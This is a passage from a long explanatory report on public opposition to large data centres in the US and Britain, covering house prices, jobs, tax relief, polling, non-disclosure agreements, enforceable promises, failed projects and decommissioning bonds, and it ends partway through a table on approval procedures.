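A large campus can take up hundreds of acres of farmland. Developers can screen the buildings with trees and earth banks, but the farmland is still lost. Whether that loss is acceptable is a judgement about what land is for, which no measurement can settle. The objection is much weaker on former industrial land. Clark and Halsey describe developers converting closed paper mills, aluminium smelters and glass factories, where a data centre is no uglier than what it replaces.

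Residents also fear that their homes will lose value, but the best American evidence suggests that home prices in the wider area rise. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. Prices rose by 2–5% where the data centre opened. Alvarez and colleagues also found sustained increases.

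Neither result rules out a loss for homes right next to a data centre. A few hundred homes could fall in value while tens of thousands rose slightly, and the average would still go up. The increase also hurts people who rent or hope to buy. In Britain, where land for housing is often scarcer, the effect could be larger or smaller, so the American percentages are a poor guide to British house prices.

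### Jobs and tax

Brookings found that a typical US county gains roughly 100–200 jobs from its first large data centre, a small gain for such a large investment, and that wages don't change. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says they had no influence on the findings.) In Britain, a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, is expected to create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million spent. Construction employs far more people, as the industry points out, but many of those jobs end when the building work does.

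The complaint about tax relief is stronger when the data centre would have come without it. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year. Brookings found that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment at sites that large technology companies build for themselves, and that these companies choose locations for their power, land and fibre connections. Much of the relief for these sites probably has no effect on where they are built. In counties with colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other companies, incentives are worth 62% of investment. Relief may well determine where those sites are built, but they also create the fewest jobs.

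A county can still gain substantial revenue when the state gives up sales tax, because it collects property tax on the buildings and often on the equipment inside. JLARC found that data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data centre industries. That money can pay for schools or keep other taxes down, and data centres house no children who need school places.

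A family living just across the county line from a data centre may hear the fans and see the power lines but get none of the tax revenue. PJM spreads its auction costs over a whole region, so households hundreds of miles away help to pay for the power stations. County officials can therefore be right that a project is good for their own budget even if it is bad for the region. Research from Georgia Tech also found that geography is decisive in whether a host community sees meaningful economic gains. The financial incentive to approve a project is weaker in England, where councils usually keep only part of the business rates from a new building.

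### Which objections drive opinion

The answer depends on how researchers ask. When people choose from a list, costs tend to come first. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gives the results of a May survey of 1,000 US adults, who could pick several things they would think about if a company proposed a data centre in their community:

| Consideration | Share choosing it |
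|---|---|
| Higher energy or water prices | 58.8% |
| Negative environmental effects | 50.4% |
| AI or automation putting people out of work | 43.7% |
| Harm to society from AI | 36.5% |
| More local jobs | 27.1% |
| More local tax revenue | 26.7% |
| Benefits to society from AI | 13.6% |

The list didn't include noise, views or quality of life, so respondents couldn't rank them first. It also combined energy and water prices. In another American poll, covered in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, electricity costs outranked noise and environmental damage. But when the University of Virginia let people explain their views in their own words, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment". In Britain, 70% of the 1,000 people in Savanta's survey for environmental groups said they would worry about their household water supply if a data centre came to their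 area, according to Computer Weekly's *UK citizens raise red flags over environmental impacts of datacentres in poll*. That figure doesn't show how the worry ranks against others.

In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for a Harvard/MIT poll whether they would support a data centre in their area, and separately how they expected one to affect quality of life, pollution, power prices, long-term jobs and the local economy. About 40% were in favour and 32% opposed. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard professor who designed the survey, then tested which beliefs best predicted support.

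Quality of life mattered about twice as much as electricity prices in whether people supported a data centre, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. The Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, says it mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them, but that gap shrank by about half once the analysis accounted for other beliefs.

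This is good evidence that bills alone don't explain opposition, but weaker evidence about what does. "Quality of life" can include noise, traffic, pollution and views, so a developer couldn't use the result to choose between quieter fans and a smaller building. Someone who already dislikes a project for any reason is also likely to say that it would make life worse.

Experiments can separate causes better because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey gave 2,247 registered voters the water and electricity figures for the Iowa site. Some also saw the comparison with golf courses, others the comparison with homes and a smelter, and the rest only the raw numbers. More than 60% opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference. This result counts against the industry's frequent argument that people object to water use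 because they lack a sense of scale.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in Germany, which showed people invented projects with randomly varied features and measured how each feature changed their support. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's nationality had a large effect, even compared with a substantial rise in electricity prices. Yet reminding people about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and technology, barely raised their support for building more data centres. Germans may care more than Britons about who runs a site, and Americans would mostly be judging companies from their own country. But the American polls above didn't ask about the operator, so they couldn't have found such an effect.

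Money might also change some minds. The University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate they would need to support one. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 15% of the cost of the $1.6 billion data centre proposed for Menomonie. The offer was hypothetical, and people may ask for less, or refuse altogether, when a company makes a real one.

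Koyama and colleagues studied unprompted opinions about data centres in 798 Reddit posts with 102,328 comments. They used an AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, to label each post as for, against or neither. Two people also labelled a sample of 300 posts, and the model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The model classed 246 posts as against, 96 as for and 456 as neither. Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as supportive ones.

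The researchers then grouped the opposing posts by argument. About 43% were mainly about water and electricity, 34% about secrecy and disputed approvals, 13% about political campaigns such as calls for a national pause, and 8% about corporate accountability and who pays. However, the phrases with the most engagement came from just three news stories, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause.

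The 43% is probably inflated. Under the labelling rules, the model had to count any post expressing concern about water, electricity, costs or health as opposition, even if its writer might have accepted the project. The software also grouped the model's short explanations of the posts rather than the posts themselves. Reddit users aren't representative of people who live near data centres, and some of the posts were about Canada. The share about secrecy is still worth taking seriously, because neither Verasight nor the Harvard/MIT poll let respondents cite how a project was approved as an objection.

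## Why residents distrust developers

About a third of those opposing Reddit posts were mainly about secrecy and disputed approvals. Complaints like these often express distrust, meaning doubt that a developer is telling the truth or will keep its word. Distrust is different from dislike of the building. A neighbour might be happy to live near a quiet site that uses little water, but not believe that this one will be quiet. Hiding the building behind trees would not resolve that doubt, because the neighbour needs a promise that somebody can check and enforce.

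In Potters Bar, Peeroo and Wolf surveyed 204 adults and interviewed 18 people, including residents and experts. In the survey, 62% opposed the data centre and 80% felt that residents' views received little or no consideration, so at least 18% felt this way without opposing the scheme. The 80% is an imprecise measure of distrust in the developer, because some of those people may have been complaining about the council. Residents also distrusted what they saw as selective and misleading communication about the data centre.

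American evidence suggests that people distrust data centre developers more than some other builders. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which the University of Virginia's National Security Institute randomly assigned 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Participants rated how willing the company behind it would be to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead. On these measures, they rated data centre developers the most opportunistic and warehouse builders the least.

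Cole attributes the distrust to people expecting few local benefits from data centres. This is plausible, but the researchers varied the facility, not its benefits, and people may instead expect less from a company because they already distrust it. The distrust doesn't seem to be mainly about inflated job figures. Of the roughly 200 people who considered a data centre, only 15% mentioned jobs in their written comments, and one in five of those (about six people) was sceptical.

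### Non-disclosure agreements

Companies increasingly ask local governments to sign a non-disclosure agreement before serious talks begin, according to the UNC School of Government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Economic Development* (2026). The company often decides what the agreement covers. FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* quotes a Virginia agreement that protects any technical or business information that either side gives the other and identifies as confidential or proprietary, so a company can make a figure secret by labelling it confidential.

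NDAs are common but not universal. Quartz (2026) cites research that found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres. It also cites an NBC News review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states, which found that in a majority of cases local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. Some agreements last for years after the proposal and require the local government to limit the records it releases. The share was lower in Pennsylvania. *‘Out of the conversation’* (Turner, 2026) reports that a news outlet requested records from the municipalities hosting nine projects in the governor's "fast track" permitting programme. Four had signed NDAs, and officials in a fifth stopped replying.

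How much an NDA matters depends on what officials withhold because of it. In September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply water to a data centre. When the *Roanoke Rambler*, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out how much water the site would use, and the *Rambler* sued. The authority argued that the information was proprietary and that it had signed an NDA, according to WVTF (2026), a public radio station. Residents share that water supply, so they needed the figure to judge how the project would affect them.

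In other cases, officials kept the project itself secret. A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, complained that the city and the developer had known about a data centre for more than two years, but the public first heard of it in September 2025 and the city approved it in January 2026. In Hermantown, also in Minnesota, an NDA stopped the city from sharing information about Google's plan for a 1.8-million-square-foot data centre. The information came out after someone made a request under the state's public records law, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives, which reports both cases. Such laws limit what an NDA can hide, but only if someone suspects that there is information to request.

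This secrecy can also make residents distrust local officials. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) reports that a survey by Zencity, a company that measures public opinion for local governments, found declining trust in local governments to be open about the effects of data centres. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, more than 2,500 people signed a petition asking the county to publish its negotiations and financial commitments with data centre developers and to stop signing NDAs, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026).

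### Hidden operators, tax deals and job figures

Developers often combine an NDA with the use of a company whose name the public won't recognise. Quartz reported in May 2026 that Willowbend Capital had submitted permit applications for Google, whose name did not appear in the public filings. Some Virginia officials have even withheld the name of the company that signed the NDA. Caroline County released an agreement with the name blacked out, and Culpeper County's agreement calls the other side only "The Company".

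Residents who don't know the operator can't look up how noisy its other sites are, or whether it kept its promises there. Sometimes the developer is making a speculative application and has not found an operator yet, but residents can't easily distinguish this from secrecy.

Officials may also approve financial help before residents know what it is for. Beaver Dam's council created its special tax district in November 2024, three months before the public heard about a potential data centre. The council voted in public, but residents had little chance to object to a subsidy for a project that nobody had described to them. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a campaign group, argues that technology companies use NDAs to prevent public input into subsidy deals. The Beaver Dam timeline is evidence that public input was limited, but not that companies intended to limit it.

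Wisconsin residents had also seen a company cut its job forecast. In 2017 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised up to 13,000 jobs at a factory in Mount Pleasant, and in 2021 a revised contract with the state reduced the target to 1,454. Microsoft later bought land in the same area for a data centre.

British job figures can also give people reason for doubt. In September 2024 the UK government welcomed a £3.75 billion data centre in Hertsmere, the borough that includes Potters Bar. It said the project would directly create over 700 local jobs and support 13,740 data and technology jobs across the country, so only about 5% of the announced jobs were local. Even 700 looks high, because it means one job for every £5.4 million, compared with one for every £25 million at the campus in Blyth. The Hertsmere figure may include construction workers, which the Blyth figure does not.

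The British planning system leaves less room for the other practices, because people can comment on an application before the council decides it. The applicant's name may still be uninformative. For example, the company behind the Hertsmere plan was called DC01UK. British councils also have much less tax to bargain with. National government provides the main financial help for very large sites, which is cheaper energy in AI Growth Zones, so local planning committees don't vote on it.

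### Whether the case for secrecy holds up

Developers have good reasons to keep early talks quiet. Landowners who learn that one of the world's richest companies wants their fields will ask for more money, and the last one to sell can hold out for the most. Competitors who hear about a site could try to secure its electricity supply first. Detailed plans could help an attacker, and the British government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

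Officials who sign NDAs say they need them to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). A town that refuses to sign may also lose the project to a neighbour that will. In September, Governor Kelly Armstrong joined industry and economic development groups in opposing further limits on NDAs, according to Beach's *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (2026).

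These reasons can justify secrecy during early talks, but most no longer apply by the time a council holds its hearing and votes. Land prices stop being a concern once the developer has options on all the land it needs, usually before it asks for a rezoning. Security can justify hiding the layout of the server halls, but not the site's total water use, the number of generators or the value of its tax relief. Competition is a better argument, because rivals can work out from a site's power demand how much computing a company is adding. But power demand also determines much of the project's effect on bills and the grid, so residents can't comment usefully without knowing it.

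In March 2026, Microsoft became the first major technology firm to announce that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments where it builds data centres, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. This suggests that secrecy is not essential, at least for a company that can afford to pay more for land. A small developer might find the change harder.

Campaigners sometimes overstate how long developers keep details secret. Noël, of the campaign group Public Citizen, says companies conceal them until they have secured permits, subsidies and approvals. That can happen with by-right projects, which existing zoning already allows, but a rezoning requires a public hearing before approval. The hearing may come very late, and some of the figures may still be missing.

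The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes a set period in which all NDAs expire and the public can see every detail. This would deal with most of the problem if the period came before the vote, but "every detail" would include some that affect security. A Wisconsin bill would have banned NDAs on data centre projects while protecting trade secrets, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

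Few such proposals have become law. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that by 21 August 2026, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure. Business groups opposed many of the bills. In the same month, Pennsylvania's governor banned NDAs on data centre projects at state agencies under the governor's control. The ban does not cover municipalities, which had signed the four NDAs in Turner's article.

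### Which promises can be enforced

A developer that discloses everything may still break its promises. Whether anyone can enforce a promise depends on where it appears.

| Where the promise appears | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a US rezoning or special permit | Usually the local government | Usually as long as the approved use continues |
| US development agreement | The local government that signed it | The term in the contract |
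| US community benefits agreement | Whoever signed it with the developer | The term in the contract |
| English planning condition | The council | As long as the permission is in use, unless the condition ends sooner |
| English planning obligation | The council | Until the developer has done what it requires, though the developer can apply to change it after five years |
| UK Data Centre Covenant | Nobody directly, but ministers can withhold extra help | As long as the developer needs that help |
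| Company pledge or press release | Usually nobody | As long as the company chooses |

A development agreement is a contract between a developer and a local government. The government typically promises not to change its land-use rules for a number of years, and the developer promises things like new roads or payments. Residents usually can't sue if the developer breaks the agreement, so they have to rely on officials to enforce it, possibly the same officials who signed the NDA.

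A community benefits agreement can give residents more power, because a local group can sign it and then go to court itself to enforce it. Few seem to exist for data centres. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a search that began in early 2026 and involved interviewing experts and tracking local ordinances. The agreements were hard to find, partly because non-disclosure agreements often cover the negotiations. FAS also warns that a data centre's tax breaks could be worth more than the benefits the community receives.

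Residents should also check which company has signed. If it is a new company with few assets, winning a court case against it may be worth little unless its parent company has guaranteed the promise. The developer may also sell the site. A contract does not automatically bind the buyer, so it needs a clause requiring any new owner to take on the same duties.

English planning law deals better with the sale of a site. A planning condition is a requirement attached to planning permission, such as a noise limit, and it applies to whoever owns the site. If the owner breaks it, the council can serve a formal notice, and ignoring that notice is a criminal offence. A planning obligation, often called a Section 106 agreement, is a legal deed that also binds later owners. It can require payments or work that a condition can't, such as money for a junction or a training scheme. Neighbours can't enforce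 either themselves, but they can press the council to do so.

However, the promise has to be in one of those documents. In the Iver case, west of London, the permission did not make the developer's climate promises binding. Job forecasts are especially hard to make binding. A council can require a developer to advertise vacancies locally or fund apprenticeships, but it can't realistically make a company employ 400 people in a building that needs 50.

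### The Data Centre Covenant

In October 2026, the British government published its own list of promises, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). It contains tests that all data centres are "encouraged to meet", and that "strategic" data centres must meet to qualify for additional government action. A developer that doesn't want the extra help can therefore ignore the tests, although it must still follow ordinary planning and environmental law.

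Some of the tests are specific enough to check. New sites should achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means using no more than 0.3 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit the computers use. Strategic data centres should also report their energy and water use every year. But developers should also reuse waste heat "wherever practical" and pay their "fair share" of energy costs, and people could easily disagree about what those phrases require.

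Strategic developers must also agree a Local Benefit Plan, which commits them to "substantial investment" in priorities such as transport, parks and town centres. The amount depends on the development's size, but the Covenant gives no formula. This money is in addition to Section 106 payments and the Community Infrastructure Levy, a charge on new buildings that helps pay for local infrastructure.

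A Local Benefit Plan would be much stronger if the developer also signed it as a contract. Ministers have the most influence before construction, while the developer still needs their help, and may have little left to withhold once the data centre is running. A council can't grant planning permission in return for benefits unrelated to the development. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a wind turbine developer's offer of a community fund was not a valid reason to approve the turbine. A new park might improve local opinion of a data centre, but a planning committee may have to ignore the park when deciding the application.

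### Whether local investment buys support

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute has tested what kinds of local investment Americans would prefer from developers. It randomly assigned participants to four conditions and surveyed them before and after, so it can separate the effect of an offer from the opinions people already held. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the experiment without giving the results, so the available numbers come from studies that are worse at showing cause and effect.

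The University of Virginia's June survey asked non-supporters what tax rebate would win their support. The median answer rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $25,000 for those earning $75,000–150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. The same rebate for everyone would therefore win over more poor residents than rich ones. A rebate is also among the easiest promises to check, because residents can see whether the money arrives. Non-supporters who wanted more than $1 million, though, probably had reasons beyond doubting the developer's word.

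The Rainey Center, an American policy organisation, tested messages in favour of data centres on voters. After hearing about upgrades to the electricity grid, 42% became more supportive, 33 points more than the share who became less supportive. For community benefits, such as local funds and jobs, the difference was 28 points. These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because the voters heard only the favourable message, while residents of a real town would also hear from opponents.

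Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, also reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakened when companies committed to paying for related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. But someone who no longer wants a statewide pause may still oppose a data centre near their home.

Voters also care whether a promise is binding. Large US technology companies have signed a "Ratepayer Pledge" to protect households from higher electricity bills, but TechSpot notes that it has no legal force. In the Rainey Center's survey, 61% wanted to make the pledge binding law, and 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough.

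## The fear of failed and abandoned projects

Even a binding promise is worth little if the company that made it no longer exists. In *No Bonds, No Data Center*, Pinsley imagines developers vanishing when the AI boom cools and leaving a Pennsylvania township with "a dark shell full of generators, batteries, diesel, and nobody's phone number". No large AI data centre is known to have ended this way, and none has yet left environmental ruin. But nearly all are too new to have reached the end of their working lives, so this is weak evidence about what will happen in the 2040s.

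Some projects already fail before they open. A developer may get permission and build nothing, or clear the land and then stop. A utility may build power lines for a data centre that never opens. A working site may also close early, though that is still mostly a fear about the future.

### Permission granted but nothing built

A large data centre planned for 157 acres of desert near Henderson, Nevada, won approval in 2025. By August 2026 the deal had fallen through and the new buyer's name was secret, according to *Henderson Data Center Deal Falls Through, New Buyer Kept Secret* (Sheehan, 2026).

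This kind of failure does little physical harm. The developer loses what it spent on plans and land options, and the council loses tax revenue it may have been counting on. The land can usually stay as it was or be put to another use. After one developer dropped a data centre plan near Atlanta, the landowner decided to pursue housing there instead, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026).

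Neighbours suffer mainly from not knowing what will happen to the site, because another company may buy it and use the permission. Sometimes they can't find out who will decide. In Ransom Township, Pennsylvania, a company bought more than 500 acres for a data centre. The only person named on its incorporation papers now says he has sold his shares, and he declined to identify the other shareholders, according to WVIA's *Future of Ransom Twp. property uncertain as developer says 'no plans'* (2026).

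Projects that are never built are probably by far the most common failure. The government expects Britain to add only about 8% of the capacity developers have proposed by 2030, although some of the rest may open later. In the United States, developers cancelled 26 projects in December 2025 and January 2026, compared with one in October, according to Guardian figures cited in Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). Many projects end before they get permission, and some end after losing it. QTS gave up the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia in July 2026 after a court cancelled the project's rezonings, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

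### Land cleared and work stopped

Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, shows how a project can stall after work on the site begins. In October 2025 the developer, Fermi America, raised $746 million by selling shares to the public, and workers began clearing land. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) follows the project through satellite images and company filings. A prospective tenant agreed to provide $150 million for construction, then pulled out. Fermi said in February 2026 that it had paused work. The site looked essentially the same in April, when Fermi had planned to open its first million square feet.

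Without a tenant, Fermi was short of construction money and had no finished design. Tenants typically design the cooling systems, and builders need that design before they can proceed, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). In August, Fermi (2026) announced a binding lease with TensorWave, an AI computing company, for 222 MW from the second half of 2027. The site stalled but was not abandoned, although the first phase is only about 1% of the 17 GW Fermi had advertised.

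Cleared land can cause damage when a project stalls. Rain washes bare soil into streams and on to neighbouring land, so someone has to maintain the barriers and drainage ponds. In July 2026 heavy rain overwhelmed the barriers at a data centre construction site in Mason County and sent muddy water on to residential properties, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *WVDEP Issues Enforcement Order Following Stormwater Violations at Monarch Cloud Campus* (2026). The site was active, so the department could order the company to repair the barriers, and the company said it was cleaning up the homes at its own expense. If the company had gone bankrupt, the homeowners or the state might have had to pay.

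Wildlife loses its habitat when the land is cleared, even if the data centre never opens. Grass can grow back within a year or two, but mature woodland takes decades.

Delays are common at this stage, and permanent abandonment looks rare so far. Data Center Frontier cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the capacity due to open in 2026 could be late. Courts can also cause delays. *Judge halts Google data center project in Minnesota* (Obando, 2026) reports that a judge halted Google's project in Pine Island in June 2026, and that the main contractor estimated the delay could cost about $5 million or more. Google can easily afford that, but a small developer with no tenant might not.

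### Power lines and plants built for demand that never comes

A utility that builds a power line or substation for a data centre usually recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. If the data centre never opens, the other customers may have to cover its share. An abandoned project could therefore affect far more people than those who live near the empty site.

The likelihood that projects will fail or be abandoned is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many of the requests for power are duplicates. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused new grid connections for data centres and called for an audit of every data centre waiting to connect. The pause affected almost 49.8 GW of projects, about 20% of the capacity planned in the United States, according to analysts cited in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026).

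Customers can also lose money on forecasts alone. If the data centres that PJM expects never arrive, households in its region will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

Some of the equipment would still be useful. A new factory or housing estate could take over a spare substation, especially where electricity demand is growing anyway. The environmental damage is harder to reverse. Utilities have to keep the ground under a high-voltage line clear of tall trees for as long as it stands, even if it carries little power.

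### A working site that closes early

When the Federation of American Scientists interviewed local officials and others about data centres, several said they did not know of any that had shut down or been formally decommissioned. Companies have closed older, smaller data centres, often when they moved their computing to the cloud, so the interviews mainly suggest that local governments have almost no experience of a large one closing.

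PA Environment Daily (2026) compares data centres with American shopping malls. Towns rezoned land for malls in return for jobs and tax revenue. When the main shops left, the towns lost revenue, still had to pay for maintenance, and were left with large areas of paved land that were difficult to reuse. An abandoned data centre could also leave behind diesel tanks that leak into soil and groundwater, and batteries that catch fire.

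The law firm Taft is more optimistic about the buildings. Its *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development* points out that an empty data centre has strong floors, utility connections and road access, so a new owner may be able to convert it for warehousing or light industry. That is plausible for one building near a motorway, but less so for ten on a remote campus, where there may be little demand for warehouses. The site's grid connection is very valuable today, but it could lose much of that value if demand for AI computing fell everywhere at once. Such a fall is also the most likely reason for many sites to close at the same time.

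### Why speculative applications raise the risk

A speculative application comes from a developer with no committed operator, power connection or funding. The developer often hopes to sell the site after permission has raised its value. This can lead to a real data centre, but the developer can make money without finding out whether the project works. The company that makes promises to residents may also no longer be involved when those promises fall due.

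In March 2026 Jason Bak, head of the Canadian company Green Data, proposed a data centre on 10,000 acres in Socorro County, New Mexico. *A Canadian developer's New Mexico data center pitch may be dying* (Bowling, 2026) found that the company had never built a data centre. Bak's project at a closed factory in Murphysboro, Illinois, began as a plan for a cryptocurrency mine and ended in 2023. Bak says the local utility couldn't provide enough power and the building was in poor condition. A deal for a former Motorola campus in Harvard, Illinois, also fell through. In June the university that was a potential partner in Socorro halted the project, partly because it didn't own enough adjoining land.

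Bak compares development to prospecting, in which some sites yield nothing, and points to successful wind farms in Ireland and British Columbia. The comparison makes sense for an investor with several sites, but is less reassuring for a town that has only one and may turn away other buyers while it waits.

Residents and councils can look for three main signs that a project is more than speculation:

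| | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A signed lease, or an operator that owns the site | "Advanced talks" with an unnamed tenant |
| Grid connection | A signed agreement with dates and a deposit | An enquiry or a place in the queue |
| Finance | Money committed to construction | An estimate of what the project will cost |

A project can have some of these and still stall. Fermi had a deal with the utility Xcel Energy for 200 MW before it had a tenant, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*. Experienced developers can stall too. Crusoe is building a 1.2 GW campus in Texas that OpenAI will use, but it paused a Wyoming project after failing to win customers including Google, according to Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026).

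Rich operators also abandon projects, but they can afford to limit the harm. In April 2025 Microsoft halted a $1 billion plan for three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and said it would keep two of them as farmland (Fortune, 2025). It kept the land and said it would still pay for promised road and utility upgrades, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Microsoft Pulls Away from Data Center Plans in Ohio* (2025). The construction magazine ENR reported that the mayor of Heath, one of the three places, told a local television station that the town had not lost anything it already had. When Amazon dropped a $427 million plan for a George Washington University campus in Virginia, it pledged land donations worth $65 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*.

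Speculative proposals make it hard to estimate the total effect of data centres in Scotland. In December 2025 the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland and an environmental law centre asked ministers to publish an analysis of data centres' combined impact on the grid, energy prices and climate targets. Counting every proposal would exaggerate that impact, since many of the proposed centres will never open. But leaving out proposals without an operator could understate it, because a developer may find an operator after getting planning permission.

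In September 2026, on the day the Scottish Parliament backed a pause on decisions, ministers said that every data centre above 50 MW would need an environmental impact assessment, according to *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* (Jones, 2026). The cost of an assessment may discourage the weakest speculative applications. But an assessment covers a data centre's effects on its surroundings, so it would not show whether anyone will pay to build it.

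### Restoration bonds and decommissioning rules

A restoration bond gives a local government money to clear a site if the owner doesn't. Illinois commonly requires this kind of security for wind farms, solar farms and oil wells, but it is much rarer for commercial buildings. PA Environment Daily found that many data centre approvals in Pennsylvania did not require a bond before construction.

Some counties have begun to adopt or draft rules for decommissioning data centres. Bradford County, Pennsylvania, requires financial security worth at least 125% of the estimated cost of demolition. An independent expert makes the estimate and the county engineer checks it, according to Pinsley. Susquehanna County (2025), also in Pennsylvania, has written decommissioning into its development rules. Jefferson County, Iowa's *Draft Data Center Ordinance* includes financial security, and a draft from Mercer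 County, North Dakota (2026) has a section on restoring the site.

Taft describes problems with each form the security can take. A surety company may promise to pay, but only in narrowly defined circumstances, and it may be reluctant to make a promise that lasts for decades. A bank's letter of credit reduces how much the developer can borrow. Cash in a separate account is the easiest for a county to collect, but it ties up money the developer needs for construction, and the developer may prefer a county that doesn't ask for it.

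The bond amount is also difficult to set. Suppose a county approves a 300 MW campus, and an engineer estimates that demolition would cost $40 million and that the owner would recover $15 million by selling copper, steel and generators. The net cost would be $25 million. The county adds 25% as a safety margin and requires a bond of about $31 million.

The campus closes 15 years later. Demolition costs have risen by 4% a year to $72 million. Many other data centres are closing at the same time, so the used equipment sells for only $5 million. That leaves the county with a $67 million bill, and its bond covers less than half of it.

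| Invented example | Bond never updated | Bond updated in year 10 | Updated in year 10, ignoring resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated demolition cost | $40m | $59m | $59m |
| Expected resale value | $15m | $15m | Not counted |
| Bond, at 125% of the net cost | $31m | $55m | $74m |
| Actual net cost in year 15 | $67m | $67m | $67m |
| Shortfall | $36m | $12m | None |

The extra 25% was far too small to make up for 15 years of rising costs. Regular updates would have solved most of the problem, and ignoring the resale value would have solved the rest. However, the developer would have had to pay for a much larger bond, and a county competing for investment might not insist on one.

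If the county doesn't require the bond until the data centre opens, it has no protection against a developer that clears the land and then runs out of money. The agreement in St. Louis, Missouri, requires a decommissioning plan only after the site has been vacant for more than a year, when the owner may have no money left to carry it out. One official told the Federation of American Scientists that local governments should approve a decommissioning plan when they approve the data centre.

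Marysville, Ohio, has stronger financial protection. If its data centre stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100% of the taxes for that year and the two before it. A lien, a legal claim on the property, secures this payment. But the agreement lets the developer transfer its obligations to a related company or a buyer without the city's approval, and the developer is released from them once it gives notice. Frederick County, Maryland, by contrast, requires its written approval for a transfer and binds every later owner. It also requires lenders with a right to sell the property to put the county's claim ahead of their own.

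### Deadlines and minimum payments

Expiry dates stop unused permissions from lasting indefinitely. In England, planning permission normally lapses after three years unless the developer has started work. American special permits often have a deadline too, but a rezoning usually stays in place until the local government changes it. Some agreements also protect the developer from new rules, as in DeKalb, Illinois, where local laws passed after the approval don't apply to the project unless the developer accepts them.

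In England, a fairly small amount of work, such as digging a trench for foundations, can be enough to stop a planning permission from expiring at its deadline. This gives a developer with no tenant a reason to start digging before it is ready to build. A council can reduce this risk by forbidding major site clearance until the developer has shown that it has a grid connection and the money to build, although the council would need a sound planning reason for this condition.

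The main remedy for unused power lines is a special electricity tariff for very large customers. These customers must pay for most of the power they reserve, even if they use less, and pay an exit fee if they leave before the contract ends. The utility AEP Ohio proposed such a tariff for data centres. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed it as discriminatory, but Ohio's regulator approved a version in July 2025. Under that version, new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. If the invented 300 MW campus opened but used only 100 MW, it would still pay for 255 MW.

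This also makes it expensive to reserve power for a project that may never happen. But power lines can last for 40 years or more, so other customers could still have to pay for them in later decades. A local tariff also doesn't refund what households across a region have paid to keep extra power stations available.

The company also has to be able to pay. Fermi was negotiating $4 billion of "nonrecourse" loans, which let a lender recover its losses only from the project's assets. A utility that signs a contract with a separate project company can face the same limit, so it needs a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company before it starts building.

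## How American local governments approve, pause and ban data centres

A local government can demand a bond or a deadline from a developer only if it has a decision to make about the project. The procedure that applies to a data centre therefore determines what officials can ask of the developer and what residents can do to stop the project.

| Procedure | Who decides | What objectors can do |
|---|---|---|
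| By-right approval | Planning staff, using fixed standards | Show that the design breaks a standard, or get the code changed before the developer applies |
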